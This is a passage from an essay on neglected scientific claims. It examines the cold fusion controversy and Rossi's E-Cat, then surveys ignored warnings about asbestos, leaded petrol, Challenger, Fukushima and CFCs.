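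Physicists had good reason to be surprised. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so fusion normally takes temperatures of millions of degrees. Palladium absorbs a great deal of deuterium, but the nuclei in the metal are farther apart than the two nuclei in a molecule of deuterium gas, which does not fuse at a measurable rate.

The heat is also easy to get wrong. Suppose a cell runs at 5 volts and 1 amp, and so uses 5 watts. About 1.5 watts goes into splitting the heavy water into deuterium and oxygen. An experimenter who assumes that these gases leave without recombining expects the other 3.5 watts as heat. If all the gas recombined inside the jar, the cell would give off the full 5 watts, 43 percent more than expected. Recombination alone could not explain a fourfold gain, but it could easily explain the much smaller gains that other laboratories reported later.

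### What fusion should have produced

When two deuterium nuclei fuse, about half the time they make helium-3 and a neutron, and about half the time they make tritium and a proton. Very rarely they make ordinary helium and a powerful gamma ray. The average energy released is about 3.65 million electron volts, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so one watt of fusion heat requires

1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions per second,

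and should release nearly a trillion neutrons per second. Anyone standing a metre from the jar would receive a fatal dose within hours. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 neutrons per second, some 20 million times too few for even one watt. They recognised the gap and suggested that some unknown nuclear process was producing most of the heat.

Fleischmann and Pons's evidence for the 40,000 neutrons was also faulty. Hydrogen nuclei in the surrounding water bath should absorb escaping neutrons and give off gamma rays of 2.22 million electron volts. Fleischmann and Pons published a peak at that energy. Physicists at MIT pointed out that the peak was narrower than the detector could have recorded and lacked the broad shoulder such gamma rays always leave at lower energies. Messinger and colleagues, who defend further research on cold fusion, agree that this was a blunder and that the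 attempt to correct it "leaves much to be desired".

The missing radiation was more damaging than any failure to reproduce the heat, because it counted against the original experiment. A mistake in measuring heat would explain both the extra heat and the missing neutrons. A nuclear explanation needs the nuclei to overcome their repulsion, fuse without producing the usual particles, and pass the energy to the metal without emitting gamma rays. The nuclear chemist John Huizenga later called these the three miracles of cold fusion.

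### The scramble to reproduce it

Researchers around the world built their own cells within days, often working from press reports and faxes, and some soon announced positive results. A group at Georgia Tech reported neutrons in April and withdrew the claim a few days later, after finding that its detector was responding to heat. In a June summary for the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989), researchers at Sandia National Laboratories also reported "unexpected" false positives for both single neutrons and bursts. Their Utah-type cells had run for up to 45 days without producing excess heat, tritium or neutrons.

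On 1 May the American Physical Society held a special session in Baltimore. Steven Koonin, a Caltech theorist, argued that fusion at the claimed rate was not credible. His colleague Nathan Lewis, a chemist, reported that Caltech's own cells had produced nothing unusual. Lewis also criticised the Utah measurements, saying that a thermometer in a poorly stirred cell may sit in a hot spot, that some of the heat might be stored chemical energy, and that there were too few control experiments. Pons and Fleischmann had declined an invitation to speak. *Cold Fusion Dispute Boils; Panelists Ridicule Claims*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that they were in Washington to meet White House officials and that the panel reached no verdict on Jones, who had claimed far fewer neutrons and no useful heat.

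David Goodstein wrote in *Engineering & Science* (1994) and elsewhere that his Caltech colleagues had ended the matter that day, but the evidence against the claim took longer to collect. *Nature* published three large negative studies between July and November. Physicists from Yale and Brookhaven, using very sensitive detectors, found no neutrons or gamma rays above the background. Caltech found no excess heat, neutrons, tritium or helium. Harwell, Britain's atomic energy laboratory, tried many kinds of palladium and three designs of calorimeter, the instrument that measures heat, and also found no sign of fusion.

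Some scientists were still interested. In October the National Science Foundation and the Electric Power Research Institute brought supporters and sceptics together in Washington. Edward Teller, famous for his work on the hydrogen bomb, called the subject a "low probability road into a thoroughly new area" and argued for continuing the work as pure science.

### The energy department's panel

James Watkins, the US energy secretary, asked for an expert assessment in April. In a letter of 17 May, the Department of Energy (1989) told a concerned physicist that it too wanted to bring the debate to "an early conclusion". Huizenga co-chaired the panel with Norman Ramsey, a Harvard physicist who won a Nobel Prize that October. *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021) says the panel worked for six months, visited six laboratories and studied at least 114 papers and other communications.

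The panel's July draft called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*. The final report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), kept that judgment and added that such fusion would contradict everything physicists had learned about nuclear reactions in the previous half century.

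Ramsey nearly resigned over the report's tone. At the panel's last meeting, on 31 October, he offered to stay if his colleagues added his preamble, and they agreed. In it, he wrote that scientists can usually confirm or disprove a simple discovery within a few months, but that even the strongest supporters of cold fusion admitted their experiments did not work consistently. Any good experiment that found nothing could therefore be "discounted as merely not working for unknown reasons", and a theory that ruled cold fusion out could be dismissed on the grounds that nobody had found the right theory yet. He added that "even a single short but valid cold fusion period would be revolutionary", so the panel could not say that it had disproved every claim.

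Ramsey meant his preamble to soften the report, but it also describes what is wrong with the claim. If defenders can excuse any failure, no experiment can refute the claim, and a scientist has little reason to spend the next year on it. But the preamble is also fair to the defenders, because an effect that appears only sometimes, for reasons nobody understands, may still be real. Early transistors were erratic until engineers learned to purify the materials.

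*Reading the ERAB report again*, a commentary on Montclair State University's website, argues that the field should have had at least five years to develop before any official inquiry. That timetable would have been reasonable for an ordinary laboratory effect, but the Department of Energy could hardly have waited that long after two chemists had publicly claimed they could generate energy in a jar and Utah was already spending public money on the work. The Christian Science Monitor's *REVIEW PANEL FINDS NO PROOF OF COLD FUSION* reports that four American and Canadian scientists who later reviewed the Utah experiments found evidence of excess heat but no proof that fusion had caused it.

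### Were the failures replications?

Messinger and colleagues argue that scientists rejected cold fusion because of failed experiments that were not true replications. To replicate an experiment, a laboratory needs its full protocol and has to match the important conditions. Fleischmann and Pons's paper of April 1989 left out or described vaguely how they prepared the palladium and loaded it with deuterium, the shape of the cell, the calibration and the controls. Their patent application had more detail, but it became public only about a year later, so most laboratories improvised.

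The number of cathodes tested also matters. Peter Hagelstein, an MIT researcher who has worked on cold fusion since 1989, reports that Fleischmann and Pons claimed excess heat in only 10 to 20 percent of their palladium cathodes, while the well-known negative experiment at MIT tested one. If one cathode in ten produces excess heat, a laboratory that tests a single cathode will see nothing nine times out of ten. It would need to test 29 cathodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the effect, or 14 if one in five works.

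Defenders also think some of the early laboratories found no excess heat because their palladium held too little deuterium. In 1993 American and Japanese groups reported that excess heat appeared only when the palladium held more than about 0.85 deuterium atoms for each palladium atom, and that it nearly always appeared above this level. Caltech's cathodes had reached about 0.8. Goodstein heard this from his friend Francesco Scaramuzzi, an Italian physicist whose neutron detector under the Gran Sasso mountain had recorded occasional bursts of neutrons. Goodstein writes that when Scaramuzzi presented the threshold to physicists in Rome, they listened politely but did not take in what he was saying.

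This is a good criticism of how much weight people put on the early failures. A failed attempt with the wrong recipe is weak evidence about the right one. The criticism doesn't help the original claim much, though, because Fleischmann and Pons themselves had left out the recipe.

The Harwell group tested dozens of cells with advice from Fleischmann, and also failed. If one cathode in ten worked, the chance of 100 independent tests all failing would be about 1 in 38,000, though the tests were not independent if every laboratory lacked the same ingredient. The radiation evidence does not depend on whether other laboratories had the right recipe, because a group of physicists monitored Pons's own cells in Utah and saw no sign of fusion. *Nature* published their results in 1990.

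The threshold has not held up well as an explanation either. If heat nearly always appeared above a known level of loading, the groups that could reach that level should have had a dependable demonstration by the mid-1990s. Yet in 2021 the US government's programme for the field said that no widely accepted, repeatable experiment existed. Michael McKubre, who led cold fusion research at the laboratory SRI International and helped establish the threshold, complained in 2008 that after almost 20 years he knew of only one exact replication of the Utah work by his own side, done by a team of French engineers. The team reported extra heat of 0 to 5 percent below 70 °C, about 10 percent at higher temperatures, and up to 150 percent when the cell was boiling. Heat is hardest to measure during boiling, because droplets of liquid can escape with the steam and make it seem that more water has boiled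 away than really has.

The biologist Jerry Coyne gave another common answer in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015). He thinks the rewards outweigh the stigma, because anyone who confirmed cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize and give the world cheap energy. This is true for someone who expects to succeed, but a young physicist who gives cold fusion a 1 percent chance has to weigh a very unlikely prize against a likely loss of reputation. Coyne also called cold fusion theoretically impossible, but ended the post by saying it would be foolish to rule it out forever.

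Some of the hostility was real and did harm. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, submitted a paper in August 1989 that proposed a mechanism and some experiments to test it. The reviewers treated it with what he called contempt, and he resigned from the American Physical Society. A year after the announcement, an editor at *Nature* asked in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner. Such hostility would have discouraged anyone less famous from testing Schwinger's mechanism, though it doesn't show that the mechanism was right.

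Messinger and colleagues call their history "partial" in both senses. They disclose that two of them have received money from the Anthropocene Institute, in addition to their place in a government-funded project. The institute's president, Carl Page, has invested in Brillouin Energy, a company that says it is developing cold fusion reactors. Their factual points about the missing protocols are easy to check and mostly sound. Their stake is a reason to be more careful with their judgment that scientists "with high probability" threw away interesting new science.

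### Later searches

In 2004 the Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to reassess cold fusion. They disagreed about the evidence, but nearly all agreed that agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals. Researchers in the field complain that the funding never followed. Some outsiders changed their minds after looking more closely. In 2009 the television programme *60 Minutes* sent the physicist Rob Duncan to a laboratory in Israel for two days. He had assumed that cold fusion was discredited, and he came back convinced that the excess heat was "quite real". He later founded a research institute at the University of Missouri with $5.5 million of philanthropic money. By 2016 its director was convinced there was an energy source to find, but the institute had not produced an experiment that convinced other physicists.

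Google ran the most serious search by people with no prior commitment, and it found no evidence of cold fusion. The researchers said in 2019 that they had struggled to create the conditions supporters consider necessary, and so could not rule cold fusion out. The objection about missing protocols applies here too, but it would apply to any search done now.

ARPA-E, the energy department's agency for risky research, held a workshop in 2021 and then gave about $10 million to eight projects. The agency described the field as stuck because researchers needed money to produce the rigorous results that funders required. It asked for experiments that look for neutrons, gamma rays and charged particles rather than heat, since a small amount of unexplained heat would not persuade nuclear physicists. The goal was one "reference experiment" that any competent laboratory could repeat.

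The results so far are thin. In January 2026 Messinger and colleagues could cite one early report that they took as a sign the programme was succeeding, and one recent experiment that might serve as the reference. They did not claim that independent laboratories had repeated the experiment. A related European project has reported signs of a new way for deuterium nuclei to react at very low energies, but its evidence comes from nuclear physics experiments, not from a device that produces useful heat.

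### The 2025 *Nature* paper

In August 2025 *Nature* published a positive result from a group led by Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia who had also led the Google-funded paper. The university's announcement, *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025), reports that loading a metal target with deuterium can raise fusion rates. This does not vindicate Fleischmann and Pons's 1989 claims.

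*Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target* (Chen, Maiwald and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a small particle accelerator fired deuterium ions at a piece of palladium. Some of the ions lodged in the metal, and later ions hit them and fused. As deuterium built up in the target, the fusion rate rose and then levelled off. The researchers then switched on an electrochemical cell attached to the palladium, which pushed more deuterium into it. The fusion rate rose by 15 percent on average, with an uncertainty of about 2 points, according to the abstract of the preprint, *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*.

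The fusion rate probably rose because electrochemical loading put more deuterium in the beam's path. The accelerator still supplied the energy that overcame the repulsion between nuclei. The paper shows that a cell running on a few volts can change the rate of a nuclear reaction, which is new and possibly useful. It does not show that fusion happens in loaded palladium without a beam. Space Daily reports that the experiment measured neutrons, not heat. Nature Asia (2025) gives the output as about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input, and the process is unlikely to become a source of energy, according to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025).

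The experiment also shows how sensitive neutron counting is. A billionth of a watt is about 1,700 fusions per second, and the researchers could measure a 15 percent change in that. Fleischmann and Pons claimed to have produced watts of heat, and if that heat had come from the same reaction, the neutrons would have been impossible to miss. Researchers at Berkeley Lab (2026) and the University of California, Davis, have since developed another method, in which alpha particles from a radioactive source set off fusion in metal loaded with deuterium. It gives off neutrons and protons of the usual energies, so the inventors are offering it as a radiation source that users can turn on and off.

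### Rossi's device

Price became interested in cold fusion because Andrea Rossi said in 2011 that his reactor, the E-Cat, was producing commercially useful heat from nickel and ordinary hydrogen. By December 2015 Price thought the evidence was getting stronger. Swedish and Italian physicists had published two favourable tests, experimenters in Russia and China claimed to have copied the device, and Rossi had a US patent and a wealthy American backer, Tom Darden. A one-megawatt version was reportedly running in Florida.

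Price asked why, if this was true, most of his readers had never heard of it, and he attributed their ignorance to the reputation trap. In March 2016 he was even more struck by the lack of coverage. He pointed out that the story would be worth reporting even if Rossi was a fraud, because the victims would include well-known people and institutions. He thought journalists were avoiding it because they would have had to mention that Rossi's backers did not consider cold fusion a pseudoscience.

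The year-long Florida test ended that spring. An expert the parties had appointed to validate it reported that the plant had produced many times the energy it used. Darden's company, Industrial Heat, did not believe the report and refused to pay Rossi an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, and the court filings made his claims look worse. The parties settled in 2017. That November Price went to Stockholm to see Rossi demonstrate a new version, but the demonstration did not give Price much confidence either.

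Price had also made bets at long odds with several critics. He would win if, within three years, either Rossi or Robert Godes of Brillouin Energy produced evidence making it more likely than not that their technology generated substantial excess heat. In March 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had failed but thought Brillouin had very probably succeeded, because a tester at SRI International had written three favourable reports. A few months later three physicists acting as judges ruled against him on both.

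He remained confident in the field. In 2022 he gave at least an 80 percent probability to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that planned to build a prototype boiler that year and start selling boilers in 2023. In January 2026 he and his co-authors still described a working prototype as something the company might one day release.

### Reading the silence about Rossi

Price was probably right that reputation kept some journalists away from Rossi, but he was wrong to let that make the device seem more credible. If journalists avoid cold fusion whether or not a device works, their silence about the E-Cat was not evidence either way.

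The physicist Ethan Siegel published a detailed criticism of the E-Cat in 2014, more than a year before Price's essay. According to Why Evolution Is True, Siegel pointed out that Rossi himself had put the fuel into the reactor, started it, shut it down and taken the fuel out during the supposedly independent test. Most of the testers had worked on earlier tests of his devices. Siegel wanted a reactor that ran without outside power, a proper measurement of its heat, a search for gamma rays, an analysis of the fuel before and after, and testers who had no connection with Rossi. Price mentions that sceptics suspected fraud or a persistent measurement error, but argues that both were becoming unlikely as favourable reports accumulated. However, several reports that depend on the same inventor and some of the same testers are not much stronger evidence than one.

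Independent evidence was also lacking for a simpler reason. Rossi had refused to let scientists take the E-Cat apart, even though they offered to sign confidentiality agreements. Honest inventors keep secrets too, but an inventor with a working reactor has a great deal to gain from letting a few sceptics test it, so the refusal was some evidence against him. When experts have not examined a claim, it is worth finding out whether they could have.

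An invented example suggests how much neglect and testing should each change an estimate. Suppose someone in 2014 gave cold fusion a 5 percent chance of being real. If the trap fully explained 25 years of neglect, that neglect should leave the estimate at 5 percent. If Google's researchers had an even chance of detecting a real effect, their failure to find one should lower it to about 2.6 percent. If they had only a 1 in 10 chance, because they could not load the metal properly, it should fall only to about 4.5 percent. Neither result justifies the 80 percent that Price gave Clean Planet, which rested mainly on his belief that a company reporting steady progress was unlikely to be lying or badly mistaken. He had thought the same about Rossi.

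## Warnings of harm that no quick test could settle

Semmelweis's warning was unusual because any large hospital could have tested it within a year. Most industrial hazards are harder to check because the harm may take decades to appear or may come once in a thousand years, and people have often neglected the warning in the meantime.

### The "Late lessons" reports

The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). It contains 14 histories, including those of asbestos, radiation and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The agency asked an expert on each hazard to date the early warnings, describe how people responded, and set out the resulting costs and benefits.

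All 14 histories are about true warnings that people neglected, as Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, so the histories are not a random sample of warnings. They say the editors invited industry representatives to submit cases in which governments had acted on a warning that proved wrong, but received no suitable examples. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the report for a medical journal, Maynard found this odd. He asked how anyone could recognise an unnecessary precaution, since a company that drops a drug after a worrying laboratory result never learns whether the drug would have hurt anybody.

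The European Environment Agency published a second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* in 2013. The editor chose its cases with advice from several bodies, including the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy that the asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff helped to found. The agency wanted authors who had already studied their cases extensively, and some had been involved in them. David Gee, who started the project and co-wrote the asbestos chapter, had visited asbestos plants as a trade union safety adviser, so he knew things an outsider would not, but he was not neutral. The reports are a good source on how people treat true warnings but a poor one on how many warnings are true, although the 2013 volume includes a count of false alarms.

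### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that policymakers received her report and two similar ones by other women inspectors, and that the reports were "not refuted but simply ignored".

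The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, examined a 33-year-old man who had spent 14 years in an asbestos factory. The man said that ten people had worked in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were reportedly now taking more care over the dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody traced the other nine workers. If one young worker in ten would ordinarily have died over such a period, the chance of all nine dying would be one in a billion. Tuberculosis spreading through the workroom could have made that more likely, but either the man was mistaken or something was badly wrong. A clerk could have found out which by checking the factory's wage books against the local death register.

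In the same year a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, but French officials largely ignored the report. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The British government finally ordered a proper study after doctors near two factories described a series of deaths. E. R. A. Merewether and C. W. Price examined 363 workers and reported in 1930 that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. None of those employed for less than four years had it, but 66 percent of those employed for 20 years or more did. The true rates were probably higher, because they examined only people still well enough to work. Deane had warned about this mistake in 1898, when she wrote that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it.

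Britain had a law on asbestos dust by 1931, but inspectors prosecuted only two companies under it in the next 37 years. The law covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the builders and insulation workers who cut and sprayed asbestos.

Lung cancer was harder to prove because it usually appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes the dust. Suppose that lung cancer would normally kill 1 percent of a factory's 500 workers, and that asbestos raises this to 10 percent, but only for the 30 who started more than 20 years ago. The factory would have about eight deaths instead of five, and chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in eight. An investigator who looked only at the 30 would find three deaths where he expected 0.3, which would happen by chance less than once in 250 times. Richard Doll, an epidemiologist whom the manufacturer Turner Brothers had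 asked to study its workers, found in 1955 that those with 20 years' exposure had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress his findings, but he published them.

Doctors then discovered that asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a rare and nearly always fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. In 1960 J. C. Wagner and his colleagues in South Africa reported 47 cases, all but two in people who had been near asbestos. Some had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children. A few months' exposure could be enough, and the disease took about 40 years to appear. Most experts accepted the link by 1964.

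At any time, companies could say that dust levels were much lower than in the past and therefore safe, as Murray had in 1906, and nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 to 40 years. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". In 1965, researchers studying Turner Brothers' workers still suggested that the company might have completely eliminated the danger.

Asbestos prevented fires and insulated boilers. *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that it could save more lives than it endangered, but cited little evidence that it was irreplaceable. Some American refineries had been using mineral wool instead since the 1940s. Britain banned asbestos in 1999, and the European Union gave its members until 2005 to do the same. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. Greenpeace had an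 interest in a large number, but given the 40-year delay between exposure and disease, an earlier ban would almost certainly have reduced the toll.

### Leaded petrol

In the 1920s General Motors and its partners began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. In October 1924 the compound poisoned workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Some became violently delirious, and at least five died. The US surgeon general called a conference for May 1925. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee call it the "one day trial" of leaded petrol.

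Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial poisons, and Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that leaded petrol would endanger the public as well as factory workers. Lead builds up in the body, and millions of cars would spread it through the streets. Henderson expected the poisoning to develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. They could not point to any cases, because hardly anyone had yet breathed the exhaust for long. Frank Howard, who spoke for the manufacturers, called the additive a "gift of God" and said that fears were no reason to give it up.

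Robert Kehoe, the manufacturers' medical adviser, said the companies would stop selling the product if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, but should be free to sell it until then. Although requiring proof of safety in advance would block many harmless products, Kehoe's rule put all the risk of a mistake on the public, and the companies were best placed to look for the harm.

The surgeon general's committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported within about seven months that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It added that longer experience might reveal chronic disease and that the government must not let the investigation lapse. The government let it lapse, and for the next 40 years most of the research came from Kehoe's laboratory in Cincinnati, which the makers of leaded petrol and its ingredients paid for. The 1926 study could have detected lead poisoning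 severe enough for a doctor to notice but not slight damage to children's minds, so its reassurance had almost no bearing on what Hamilton and Henderson feared.

Kehoe believed that lead was a natural part of the human body and harmless below a certain level in the blood. He had found some even in people who lived far from any factory. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth from lead isotopes, had needed an exceptionally clean laboratory because lead from outside kept contaminating his samples. He suspected that it had also contaminated everyone Kehoe had used for comparison, and that their lead levels were therefore not natural. In 1965 he estimated that Americans had about 100 times as much lead in their blood as they would have naturally.

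The journal's editor had asked Kehoe to review the paper. Kehoe thought Patterson was naive and out of his depth in medicine, but recommended publication so that others could see the mistakes. Patterson then lost research funding from both the oil industry and the government. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) presents Kehoe as representing the industrial view of lead and Patterson the public health view. Kehoe's side had rejected Patterson's argument without measurements that refuted it. Patterson soon had more evidence from old Greenland ice, which contained a few hundred times less lead than recent snow.

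The phase-out began partly because American carmakers planned to meet new smog limits with catalytic converters, and lead ruins the platinum in them. The Oxford Lead Symposium notes that the Environmental Protection Agency also ordered reductions on health grounds, in case someone invented a converter without platinum. The industry challenged these reductions in court and lost.

The phase-out also produced some of the best evidence, because researchers could finally study a population whose exposure was changing. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in lead sold in petrol. In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than children with less. The Nation (2000) estimates that petrol exposed about 68 million young American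 children to toxic amounts of lead between 1927 and 1987. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

### *Challenger*

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his company about the Space Shuttle's booster seals six months before the launch that killed *Challenger*'s crew. A shuttle had taken off in January 1985 with its seals at about 12 °C, and engineers who examined the recovered boosters found that hot gas had blown past the seals. Laboratory tests then showed that the rubber sprang back into shape slowly when cold. In a memo of 31 July 1985 to Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Boisjoly wrote that a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company set up a small team to redesign the joint, but gave it so little support that in October one of its members began a memo with "HELP!"

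On the night before the launch, the engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at least 12 °C. NASA's managers replied that gas had also blown past a seal on a flight at 24 °C, so the cold could not be the whole explanation. That was a fair objection to the charts they had seen, which left out the flights with no damage. The engineers could have made a much stronger argument with the data from all 23 earlier flights whose boosters had been examined. The four coldest flights all had damaged seals, while only three of the other 19 did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven damaged flights would be about one in 250.

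The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. Managers said about 1 in 100,000, and working engineers said about 1 in 100. He remarked that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The 24 safe flights before *Challenger* had reassured managers. But if the risk was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, there was a 79 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record was only weak evidence for the managers' lower figure. By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two was about 39 percent at the engineers' figure and about one in a million at the managers' figure.

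Testing a full-size joint in the cold would have taken some weeks. Waiting for a warmer day would have avoided the danger without settling the argument.

### Fukushima

A Japanese chronicle records that in 869 a flood from the sea drowned about 1,000 people on the north-east coast after a great earthquake. Geologists later found sand from that tsunami, and from two earlier ones, several kilometres inland on the plain around Sendai. In 2001 Koji Minoura and colleagues estimated that such waves come every 800 to 1,100 years, and warned that another was possible soon.

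The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was south of the plain, with its main buildings 10 metres above the sea. By 2002 its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was planning for a tsunami of no more than 5.7 metres. That year the government's earthquake research office said that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off the coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant.

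A vice president, Sakae Muto, heard the result that summer and decided to ask Japan's civil engineering society to study the question. In June 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura raised the 869 tsunami at a government review of the plant's safety. TEPCO's representative said the earthquake did not seem to have done much damage, and the regulators postponed the matter. TEPCO gave the regulators the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant and its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes.

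If such waves occur roughly once every 1,000 years, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4 percent chance of being hit by one. International guidelines aimed to keep the chance of severe reactor damage below 1 in 10,000 per year, and the yearly chance of such a wave was ten times that. The warning rested on physical evidence, including sand that anyone could dig up.

TEPCO's managers argued that the 2002 assessment was too uncertain to act on, and Japanese courts acquitted those criminally charged. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court also ruled that the state was not liable, because a sea wall designed around the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual wave, which was larger and came from a different direction. TEPCO had also expected a wall to take about four years. But the company could have made the buildings watertight and moved some generators uphill in less time, without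 knowing the wave's direction. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, shut down safely. Another company had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea, partly because one of its engineers knew of the wave of 869.

### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that they would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they last until they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

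Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

Other chemists began checking the calculation at once. They already had models and instruments because scientists had been worrying since about 1970 that supersonic aircraft would harm the ozone layer. By 1976 they had found chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere, as the theory predicted, and the US National Academy of Sciences had largely supported the warning. CFC makers attacked the theory as unproven. DuPont, the largest, took a position close to Kehoe's rule, promising in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger.

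With CFCs, by contrast, other people were looking for the evidence. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) credits a petition by the lawyer Alan Miller with forcing the US government to plan for wider protection long before the science was certain. The science even seemed to weaken during these years, as estimates of the eventual ozone loss rose from about 7 percent in 1976 to 16 percent in 1979, then fell to 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

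In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 percent. Nobody had predicted this hole, which depends on ice-cloud reactions that the models left out. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 1999. About two weeks later, an Antarctic expedition announced strong evidence that chlorine was causing the hole.

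Scientists responded immediately to the warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, but governments were slower. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, from the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, describes an immediate global response. But Mégie (2006) points out that international rules came only in the mid-1980s, and the European Community's 1979 measures were a voluntary limit, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, thought the world had escaped by "good fortune rather than good judgement". Even so, the 13 years from warning to treaty were short compared with the century that asbestos took.

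People listened to the warning about CFCs mainly because it described a chain of reactions that other chemists could measure, and because many of those chemists did not depend on CFC makers for money. Governments could act before the proof was complete partly because spray cans were easy to replace. DuPont also made only a small share of its income from CFCs and could hope to sell the substitutes, whereas the company that sold the lead additive depended on it for almost all its business.

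### Three kinds of silence

| Warning | What a test needed | When evidence settled it | Main reason for inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis, 1898 | Death records of former workers | 1930 | Nobody followed up |
| Asbestos cancers, 1930s | 20 to 40 years of follow-up | 1955 to 1964 | Long delay, then company resistance |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | People with less exposure to compare | About 1980 | Makers paid for the research |
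| *Challenger*, 1985 | A cold test of the joint | 1986 | Managers overruled engineers |
| Fukushima, 2001 | Digging for sand and modelling waves | 2011 | Managers deferred a decision |
| CFCs, 1974 | Measurements in the stratosphere | 1987 to 1988 | Industry resistance, soon overcome |

Sometimes no one can test a warning when it is made. In 1955 nobody could say whether the new, lower dust levels in asbestos factories would cause cancer, because the workers had not breathed them for long enough. Under the earlier model, the lack of a refutation in such a case has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is almost no evidence for or against the warning. The European Environment Agency uses the word "ignorance" for an earlier stage, when people don't yet suspect the hazard, and dates it for CFCs to the years before 1974.

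In other cases the people able to test a claim have reasons not to. Turner Brothers had the workers' records, and Kehoe had the laboratory. A company in this position would be glad to publish a result that cleared its product and might withhold one that did not. Suppose the chance that it publishes is 60 percent if the product is safe and 10 percent if it is dangerous. Silence is then 2.25 times as likely if the product is dangerous (90 percent against 40 percent), so it is moderate evidence of harm. The makers of leaded petrol instead published reassuring studies for decades, but those deserved little weight because the same companies chose what to study and would have been slow to publish anything alarming.

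At Thiokol and TEPCO, the experts had done the analysis and largely agreed with the warning, but the people in charge overruled them or put off a decision. An outsider in 1985 might have concluded from the lack of public dispute about the booster seals that the engineers were satisfied, when the silence was due to the managers. NASA's headquarters would have put the danger at 1 in 100,000, but the engineers who worked on the rockets had a better estimate.

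The agency's 2001 preface suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more in its cases than a lack of trusted information. This fits the later history of asbestos, when officials knew the danger and barely enforced the law. It fits leaded petrol less well, because for 40 years officials relied mostly on a laboratory funded by the sellers for evidence on whether the fumes were harmful. Even with more political will in 1926, officials would first have had to fund independent research.

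## How often neglected claims prove right

Historians chose the warnings about asbestos, leaded petrol and the booster seals because those warnings were right. Nobody has directly counted how often neglected claims prove right. Researchers have counted things that are easier to find, such as papers that scientists began citing only long after publication and alarms that critics called false.

### Papers that scientists cited late

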